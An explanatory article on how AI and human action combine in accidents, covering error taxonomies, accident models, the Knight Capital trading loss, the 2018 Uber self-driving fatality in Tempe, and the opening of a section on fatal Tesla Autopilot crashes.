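# Recurring AI-linked accidents: how AI and human action combine to cause harm

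## What an AI-linked accident is, and how accidents are explained

An AI-linked accident is an unintended harmful event in which the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system was one of several causes. Most of the other causes are human. Engineers choose what the system can detect, managers decide when to release it, a driver or an official relies on its output, and a regulator decides whether anyone has to check the system. Together, these people and their organisations, rules and machines form a sociotechnical system, which can produce an outcome that none of its parts would produce alone.

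AI-linked accidents are a new form of an old problem. Since the 1970s, psychologists, sociologists and engineers have studied how accidents happen in nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and hospitals, and most of the vocabulary for AI-linked accidents comes from their work. They still disagree about many things, including whether anyone can prevent the worst accidents.

### Incidents, hazards and whether AI was involved

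*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out definitions for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event or circumstance, or a series of events, in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people developed or used an AI system or from a malfunction in it. The harm may be injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, count as hazards. An incident is serious if, for example, somebody dies, and it is a disaster if it disrupts a community or society so badly that the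 community or society may be unable to cope.

The definitions are intentionally broad so that each country can decide how much of the range to regulate. They include deliberate misuse, so it counts as an AI incident if a fraudster clones a voice with an AI tool and empties a pensioner's account. The term "AI-linked accident" excludes such cases because the fraudster meant to take the money.

In practice, it can be hard to decide whether an accident is AI-linked. First, it may be unclear whether the machine was AI. The OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives", how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Much of the software in banks and government offices falls somewhere between a model trained on millions of examples, which clearly fits this definition, and a pocket calculator, which clearly doesn't. Second, it may be unclear whether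 the machine made a difference. A doctor who follows a program's wrong advice might have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone, and the word "indirectly" doesn't specify how much the machine must have contributed.

Even the official record classifies events only roughly. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. They label the event first, then each article about it, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If the models first label an event an incident but then label two of its three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. The OECD does not verify the stories, so any count of incidents partly reflects what newspapers chose to cover.

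### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The standard vocabulary for human error comes from the psychologist James Reason. His chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* classifies errors by comparing what the person intended with what happened. Reason does not count an involuntary movement as an error, because the person did not intend to act. If the person intended to act but the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip (the person did the wrong thing) or a lapse (the person forgot something). If the action went as planned but did not achieve its aim, the plan was at fault and the error is a mistake. People make mistakes either by applying a wrong or ill-fitting rule or by improvising when they have no rule to apply.

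The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure, so an act is a violation only if the person knew they were breaking a rule. People who commit violations rarely want to hurt anybody. They break the rule to finish on time or because it gets in the way of the job.

| Term | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | The plan is sound, the action comes out wrong | A doctor writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 |
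| Lapse | The plan is sound, memory fails | A nurse gives a dose late |
| Mistake (rule-based) | The action follows the plan, but the plan rests on the wrong rule | A doctor uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble |
| Mistake (knowledge-based) | The action follows the plan, but the planner lacks the knowledge to make a good one | A junior doctor does not know that kidney patients need a different dose |
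| Violation | A person knowingly departs from a procedure | Operators at Chernobyl switch off one safety system after another |

These questions miss one kind of harm, the unintended outcome, which arises when people and machine both act as planned but the plan has effects that nobody foresaw or weighed. Suppose that a delivery firm's software shortens its routes, as the firm wanted, and the shorter routes send vans past a school at closing time. Nobody slipped or broke a rule, and the plan achieved its aim.

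These distinctions also matter for finding errors. A person who picks up the wrong key notices at the door. But in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason writes that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and that even after someone spots one, people may still argue over whether the plan was wrong.

The size of an error does not predict the size of the harm. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason describes a Welsh bus driver who in 1982 took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The bus hit a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck, and six people were killed. Psychologically, this was the same slip as switching on the kettle instead of the toaster. Reason also argues that errors are far less random than they look. British railway researchers found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share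 of the cases in which trains passed a red signal, which suggested that the cause was badly placed signals more than careless drivers.

Reason wrote about people, and his questions depend on what a person intended. Applying them to a machine requires a substitute for intention, usually what its designers or users wanted it to do. This works fairly well for a program with a narrow task. It is harder when the designers wanted one thing, the user asked for another, and the machine did something else.

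### Layers of defence

By the late 1980s Reason had shifted his focus from the errors of individuals to the organisations around them. *James Reason*, a British Academy memoir by Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues (2026), traces much of this change to the sociologist Barry Turner, who had read through British accident inquiries from 1965 to 1975. Turner found that large disasters almost always built up over years, as warnings were lost within and between organisations, and that the systems had already decayed by the time somebody made the last error. Reason called such a disaster an organisational accident, meaning one caused by many decisions across an organisation and not only by the last person's act.

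The best-known picture of the idea is a row of slices of Swiss cheese. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) explains that a hazardous technology has many layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures. Each layer has holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one layer does no harm, because the next layer stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in all the layers briefly line up and let the hazard through.

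The holes have two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as the slips, mistakes and violations in the table. Their effects are usually immediate and short-lived. With AI systems, the unsafe act may also come from the machine. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers or regulators introduced earlier, and they can remain harmless for years. Some make errors more likely, as understaffing and time pressure do. Others leave a lasting gap in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason adds that the decisions behind latent conditions were not necessarily bad.

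To prevent accidents, an organisation can look for problems such as an untrustworthy alarm before anything goes wrong, even though nobody can predict a particular slip. Blame tends to stop the search for causes at the last person who touched the controls. Reason cites a study of aircraft maintenance that judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. He argues that staff report their near misses, which he calls "free lessons", only where they trust their managers to distinguish blameless acts from culpable ones.

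### Whether some accidents are bound to happen

The American sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he classified technologies along two dimensions.

The first dimension is interactive complexity. *A discussion on the implementation of the Polar Code*, a paper on ship safety in polar waters, describes complex interactions as unintended by the design, often arising from feedback loops that engineers added for efficiency, and leading to sequences of events that nobody expects. In a linear system, by contrast, each component affects mainly the ones just before and after it, so people can work out what a fault will do. The second dimension is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow one another fast and in a fixed order, with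 little slack to pause, improvise or substitute one part for another.

A system that is only complex or only tightly coupled is manageable. Perrow classed dams as tightly coupled but linear, so their staff can practise the right response in advance. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so their staff have time to discuss unexpected problems. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures combine in ways that the staff cannot understand in the time they have. Perrow called such accidents normal because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He thought better management would not solve the problem, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgment, while tight coupling requires central control and staff drilled to obey, and no organisation could provide both at once. He concluded that society should give up some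 technologies.

A group of researchers based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan replied by studying organisations that seemed to manage Perrow's dilemma. These high-reliability organisations, as Reason recounts, included the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. All ran complex technology under time pressure with very few serious accidents. Orders normally came down the hierarchy, but in an emergency whichever experts were on the spot took control until it was over. Staff also expected failures, so they rehearsed familiar breakdowns, tried to imagine new ones, and treated a single fault as a sign of a wider problem.

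The evidence does not settle the dispute. The researchers picked their organisations for having good records, so it is hard to tell from the studies which habits produced safety and which merely accompanied it, and a few good years prove little about an accident that a plant might suffer once in several decades. Perrow's thesis has the opposite weakness, because no run of safe years, however long, counts against it. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan later examined near misses with American nuclear weapons and reached conclusions closer to Perrow's. The high-reliability approach also seems to need conditions that not every industry has. An aircraft carrier has clear goals and a crew that drills constantly on equipment it knows well, whereas staff at a company that replaces its product every few months have much less they can rehearse.

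### When nothing breaks

Perrow and Reason both start from failures and ask how several of them combine. Nancy Leveson, an American engineer and a founder of the discipline of system safety, objects that an accident can happen even when every part does its job. Her favourite example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs probably sent a brief signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. As specified, the software treated the signal as a touchdown and cut the engines while the lander was still in the air.

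Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's lessons to AI, including that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". One example is predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will occur. Engineers can adjust the model until it passes every statistical test of fairness. But if the police still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, those arrests become data for the next version of the model, and the bias returns from outside the software. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues more generally that accidents can arise from interactions between components even when each one meets its specification.

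System safety treats an accident as a loss of control over a process. The controller can be a program or a person. Dobbe explains that to steer the process safely, the controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act on the process, feedback about its state, and a model of how it behaves. Accidents often follow when that model doesn't match reality. The controller may then take an unsafe action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong moment, or stop an action too soon or too late.

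The disagreement with Reason is smaller than the rhetoric suggests, since a latent condition can be a sound decision that became dangerous in combination with another. The practical difference is where investigators look. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes the Swiss cheese model as a chain-of-events model and warns that any model's assumptions shape the results of the investigation that uses it. An investigator who thinks in layers will ask which barrier failed, while one trained by Leveson will ask what the controller believed and why no feedback corrected it. The second approach catches more, but it is hard to say where the analysis should stop once the system includes the organisation, the regulator and the market.

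### The person who watches the machine

Many AI systems have a human supervisor as the last layer of defence. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this layer is weaker than it looks. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever they could not work out how to automate. The remaining work is mostly watching, which people do badly. Even a motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The supervisor must also take over when the machine fails, which happens in difficult situations. By then the supervisor has had little recent practice and may not know what the machine was doing a moment before. As the machine improves and fails less often, the supervisor gets less practice and needs more training.

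People who supervise machines tend to show automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is a decline in watchfulness while supervising a machine that usually works, as when a driver's eyes drift from the road because the car has steered itself well for an hour. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over other evidence, as when a clerk rejects an application because the computer flagged it, even though papers on the desk support it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice.

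Automation complacency and automation bias overlap. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the experiments in 2010, traced both to the way busy people divide their attention. They found both in experts and novices, and concluded that practice and instructions do not reliably remove them. This is a serious problem for any safety plan that consists of telling people to stay alert. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes complacency as something that can affect a whole organisation when untrained and inattentive operators work with a highly reliable AI system. According to Dobbe, Leveson sees operator error as a product of the environment, so reducing it requires changing the environment.

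### Worked example: Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software update cost it more than $460 million. The automated trading program at the centre of the accident followed rules that programmers had written by hand and did not use machine learning. But *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the accident in enough detail to apply most of the terms above. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

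The program, SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the exchanges. It also contained an old function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, while preparing for a new scheme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. The leftover function, the moved counter and the reused flag were all latent conditions, and the first had been there for nine years.

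From 27 July Knight installed the new code on its servers in stages, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight. This looks like a lapse, because the plan was sound and a step was missed, although the order does not explain how that happened. It was the active failure, but an unusual one because it had no effect until the scheme opened on 1 August. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check, so in Reason's model a whole slice was missing rather than a slice having a hole in it.

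Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent a group of employees 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on the warning.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it had no counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions, roughly 1,500 a second, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute. The accident shows both of Perrow's dimensions. An unused function, a moved counter and a reused flag interacted in a way that no one had designed, and the speed of the market left hardly any time to understand it.

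Leveson's objection also applies, because no machine broke down and the old code did what its instructions specified. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS, so in Dobbe's terms the controller had no feedback.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen raised no automatic alarms, did not show the limits it was meant to help enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit, and nothing stopped trading when the total passed it. This is a clear example of Bainbridge's irony, with people as the final safeguard against a process that ran far faster than they could react. The order gives little evidence of complacency at that stage and none of automation bias. The staff were watching, but they had no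 way to stop the machine and no procedure for when to disconnect it.

Suspecting the new code, they then made things worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they activated Power Peg on those servers too. This was a mistake in Reason's sense, since the action went as planned but the plan was wrong. It was understandable, because undoing the latest change is normally a good rule, but the rule did not fit this case.

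The Knight case involved no clear violation, at least as psychologists use the term. The SEC found that Knight "willfully" broke a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access, but in American securities law the word means only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

The SEC judged that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight had reason to see the need for one beforehand, even if it is easier to see in hindsight. Other groups at the company already had written procedures for installing code, and Knight had been warned by an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened on Monday. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether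 its other systems could also send unintended orders.

### The choice of cases

Each of the eight cases that follow involves an AI system or an automated decision that people commonly discuss alongside AI, even if they dispute whether it counts. The first cases involve cars that had a person at the wheel to supervise them, the next involve recommendations that officials acted on, and the last involve AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a computer's command line. Each case has an official, first-hand or otherwise well-documented account, and together they cover the range from slips to unintended outcomes. But investigators write long reports about deaths, scandals and large losses, mostly in countries with strong courts and newspapers, so the eight cases are a poor guide to how common such accidents are or how bad a typical one is.

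## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors, computers and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

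In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage. The data show the software's output to within a tenth of a second.

### The last six seconds

The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

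Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's tracking history and treated the object as new. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the person's movement as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
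| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
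| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans a gradual slowdown |

Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right. A few of her earlier positions would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, but the software stopped using them each time it changed her classification. When it kept a classification long enough to build a new history, it assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass to her right, the direction she was walking.

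By 1.2 seconds before impact that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of the car's maximum on that road, or braking that built up faster than the software allowed. In an emergency the software held back braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. Uber told the NTSB it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Other drivers had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, though the NTSB does not say how many of those collisions followed sudden braking.

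When that second ended, the maximum braking the software was allowed to use could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash. The software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the crash fits Leveson's point about accidents in which nothing breaks. The NTSB gives two different explanations for why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk. In another, it says that the software could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks but would not predict that they would cross, and that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. The second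 explanation fits the rest of the NTSB's report better.

### The supervisor and her phone

Vasquez had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed the 11-mile test route 73 times with the software in control. Before setting off that night, she put her phone at the bottom of the centre console. According to streaming records, her account played a television show from 9:16 until 9:59, a minute after the crash.

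A camera inside the car recorded where the operator looked. According to the NTSB, she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first loop, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the section of road where the car later hit Herzberg. Her last glance down began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it, so it covered nearly all the time the software was tracking Herzberg.

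Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", as quoted in Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same hour and found that people could see much better there than the car's video suggests, in which Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. A police officer driving the same Volvo at 5 mph spotted a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez also told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no interaction.

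Uber banned phone use at the wheel, so in Reason's terms Vasquez committed a violation. The NTSB also describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The two descriptions suggest different remedies, since a company can punish violations but has to design against complacency, and Uber did too little of either. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine, so its managers knew about the problem. Yet they rarely watched videos of operators unless someone reported an infraction, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.

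### The missing safeguards

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but this system switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The companies had solved both problems by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash.

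Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second person, who sat beside the driver and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet to simplify logging and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed the company to run more cars. Vasquez began training as a sole operator on 25 October. Drivers no longer had a colleague who could help watch the road and might have objected to the phone, and they sometimes had to look away from the road to log an event. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

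The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. Those duties fell to the head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management. Uber also enforced its existing rules poorly. Its policy required a drug test after a crash, but nobody at Uber asked Vasquez to take one, even though her supervisor reached the scene straight away. A police specialist who examined her found no reason to test for drugs or alcohol.

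An Arizona state order issued less than three weeks before the crash required a written safety statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars had an operator, so the company filed no statement. The federal road safety regulator invited developers to submit safety assessments but neither required nor evaluated them.

### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited two other contributing factors, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona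 transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. Herzberg's blood contained enough methamphetamine to affect her judgment and perception.

This ranking does not list the software's errors as a separate cause. The NTSB reasons that software under development will make errors, so the company testing it has to provide other protection. That is sensible, but it leaves the person nearest to the crash at the top of the list. All six recommendations, however, went to organisations: two to the federal regulator, two to the state of Arizona, one to Uber, and one to an association of state motor vehicle officials. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, objected to calling the crash an accident, because it was "predictable and avoidable".

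The ranking also omits the road's design. Herzberg crossed from a median with decorative brick paving that looked like a footpath, although signs there told pedestrians not to cross. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

### Removing one cause at a time

The table sorts the contributions into active failures and latent conditions, and estimates what would have happened without each one if everything else had stayed the same. The entries on factory braking and tracking are based partly on simulations by Volvo and Uber, and most of the others are inferences from the timeline.

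| Contribution | Type | Likely result without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vasquez watches her phone | Active failure (violation) | She has time to avoid the crash or reduce its force |
| Herzberg crosses in front of the car | Active failure | No crash |
| The software misclassifies Herzberg and predicts the wrong path | Active failure (machine) | The car slows early |
| The software drops tracking history and does not expect people to cross mid-block | Latent condition | The car probably brakes in time |
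| Braking waits for one second | Latent condition | The alarm and gradual slowdown start a second earlier, and the car probably still hits her |
| The software will not brake hard just to soften a crash | Latent condition | Hard braking starts 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help much |
| Factory emergency braking is off | Latent condition | The car probably misses her or hits her at low speed |
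| The operator works alone | Latent condition | A colleague may see Herzberg or discourage the phone |
| Uber has no safety division and rarely checks videos | Latent condition | Managers may discover the phone use or restore a safeguard |
| Arizona does not review test plans | Latent condition | Depends on what the state would have demanded |
| The median looks like a footpath | Latent condition | Herzberg may cross elsewhere |

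Removing either braking rule alone would have made little difference, because the other would still have prevented timely hard braking. Removing both would have let the car start braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact, but the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, so going from no braking to the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds. After the crash, Uber removed both rules and raised that limit fourfold.

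Volvo's factory braking is the clearest example of a single change that might have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a real XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or slowed down sharply. In Volvo's simulations, the car could avoid Herzberg without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that she needed another 2.1 feet to get clear.

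Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which retained tracking history and allowed for people crossing mid-block. In the simulation, the software classified Herzberg correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new version contained several changes, so the simulation does not show how much each one contributed.

### Macrae's five sources of risk

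Carl Macrae, a researcher at Nottingham University Business School, used the crash to build a general framework for how autonomous systems fail. He analyzed 48 documents, including NTSB material, Uber's safety reviews and 23 press reports, and grouped the patterns he found into five sources of risk.

Structural risks arise when the parts of a system depend on one another so closely that a failure spreads. In Tempe, the software misclassified Herzberg and so predicted the wrong path for her, which ruled out early braking. The one-second delay then used up most of the remaining time. Macrae calls this a failure cascade. Technological risks come from the machine's capabilities and limits, such as the software's inability to use Herzberg's earlier positions after it reclassified her.

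Organisational risks are weaknesses in how an organisation prevents and catches errors. Uber's included its lack of a safety division and its decision to have one person watch both the road and the software. Macrae also puts regulation in this category, noting that Uber chose Arizona partly for its light rules, after California had revoked the company's licences for flouting state regulations.

Epistemic risks concern what an organisation knows and fails to learn. Uber's operators regularly met people crossing mid-block and had trained for this with motorised dummies, but the software made no allowance for it. According to press reports that Macrae cites, a test car drove on the pavement and nobody reviewed the event for several days. A few days before Herzberg's death, a manager recommended that Uber "not drive the cars more than is necessary".

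Cultural risks come from shared values and assumptions. Press reports describe heavy pressure at Uber to accumulate self-driven miles and, from November 2017, a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. A few days after setting that target, Uber reportedly restricted emergency braking. If so, passenger comfort shaped a policy that Uber told the NTSB was a precaution against false alarms. Uber could have had both motives, since braking for a false alarm is also uncomfortable, but the evidence for the commercial motive, passenger comfort, is weaker because it comes from journalists' sources at the company rather than from investigators with access to the car's data.

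Macrae's account goes further than the NTSB's in explaining why so many safeguards were missing at once. Fear of falling behind competitors encouraged Uber to count miles, and wanting more miles reportedly encouraged it to put one operator in each car. The framework's categories are less helpful for weighing causes. The one-second delay appears under structural, organisational and technological risks, with no indication of how much it mattered. It is also hard to tell from one crash which patterns are dangerous, because other developers may have had the same pressures and habits without killing anyone. Macrae describes the framework as provisional.

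### The legal outcome

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement kept the question of liability out of the civil courts and so avoided setting a precedent.

The criminal case took more than five years. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" by Uber and returned the case. In September 2020 Vasquez was facing a charge of negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV, a Las Vegas television station. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Under the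 plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

The criminal case therefore punished an active failure but did not address the latent conditions. Critics of such outcomes use the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person is blamed for a system they only partly controlled. However, Vasquez did control whether she watched television, and there is strong evidence that she was watching it.

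### Whether one person could have done the job

An attentive person in Vasquez's seat could probably have prevented this crash, but it is much less certain that one person could have stayed attentive shift after shift. The NTSB shared Bainbridge's doubts about human monitoring and had already identified overreliance on automation in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. An operator watching the road would have had two to four seconds to respond, by the NTSB's estimate. But that estimate assumes the operator would react like an ordinary driver, and Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An operator who saw Herzberg might have waited to see whether the car would slow down by itself,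 and nothing in the car would have warned the operator that it wouldn't.

It is also unclear how far complacency explains Vasquez's behaviour. People usually become complacent about machines that seldom fail, but according to press reports cited by Macrae, a human had to take over Uber's cars every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash. The test route may have been easier than most, though, since Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On the night of the crash, the software had driven for 19 minutes without Vasquez having to take over.

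Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' task was, according to Streetsblog USA. When it resumed testing in Pennsylvania in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and the cars drove no faster than 25 mph. Pennsylvania had by then issued guidance that called for a second operator or enhanced training at higher speeds. Arizona had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but left its rules unchanged. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, any other company could still test there with one operator, as Uber had done.

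## Tesla driver-assistance crashes, 2016 to 2026

Tesla, an American maker of electric cars, introduced its driver-assistance system Autopilot in 2015. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road at all times and take over whenever necessary. Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla product that also works on city streets, is Level 2 as well.

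Tesla's customers therefore do much the same job as Uber's operator in Tempe, but without training or pay. Between 2016 and 2019, three Tesla drivers died in similar crashes, the second and third after the NTSB had published its findings on the first. The NTSB can only make recommendations, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a separate federal agency, regulates cars and can order a recall.

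### Three fatal crashes

| | Williston, Florida, 7 May 2016 | Mountain View, California, 23 March 2018 | Delray Beach, Florida, 1 March 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed (and limit) | 74 mph (65) | 71 mph (65) | 69 mph (55) |
| What the car hit | The side of a trailer crossing the road | The end of a concrete barrier | The side of a trailer crossing the road |
| Limits of the system | Not designed to detect crossing traffic | Steered out of its lane; not designed to detect the barrier | Not designed to brake for crossing traffic |
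| What the driver was doing | Not watching the road; no sign of phone use | Probably playing a game on a phone | Not watching the road; not calling or texting |
| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot | Not detected for the last 6 seconds | Not detected for the last 7.7 seconds |

At Williston, a truck turned left across the road and the Tesla drove under its trailer, which sheared off the car's roof. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calculates that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Nothing in the car had broken, but its automatic emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane. None of the manufacturers that NHTSA asked had yet designed such a system to brake for crossing traffic.

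The Delray Beach crash, nearly three years later, was almost identical. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the driver switched on Autosteer only 9.9 seconds before impact, and about two seconds later the car stopped detecting his hands. That is too little time for complacency to build up, so if he relied too much on Autopilot, as the NTSB concluded, he probably came to trust it on earlier trips. The missing pressure on the wheel is some evidence that he was inattentive, though the NTSB considers it a poor measure. The stronger evidence is that he never braked for a truck in plain view.

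In the Mountain View crash, Autopilot created the hazard. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last six seconds. The car was following another vehicle past a left-hand exit, where worn lines marked off a wedge of paved road between the exit lane and the main lanes. Autosteer steered the car left into the wedge. With no vehicle ahead now, the cruise control accelerated from 62 mph towards the 75 mph set by the driver, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer. The car gave no warning, and neither it nor Huang braked.

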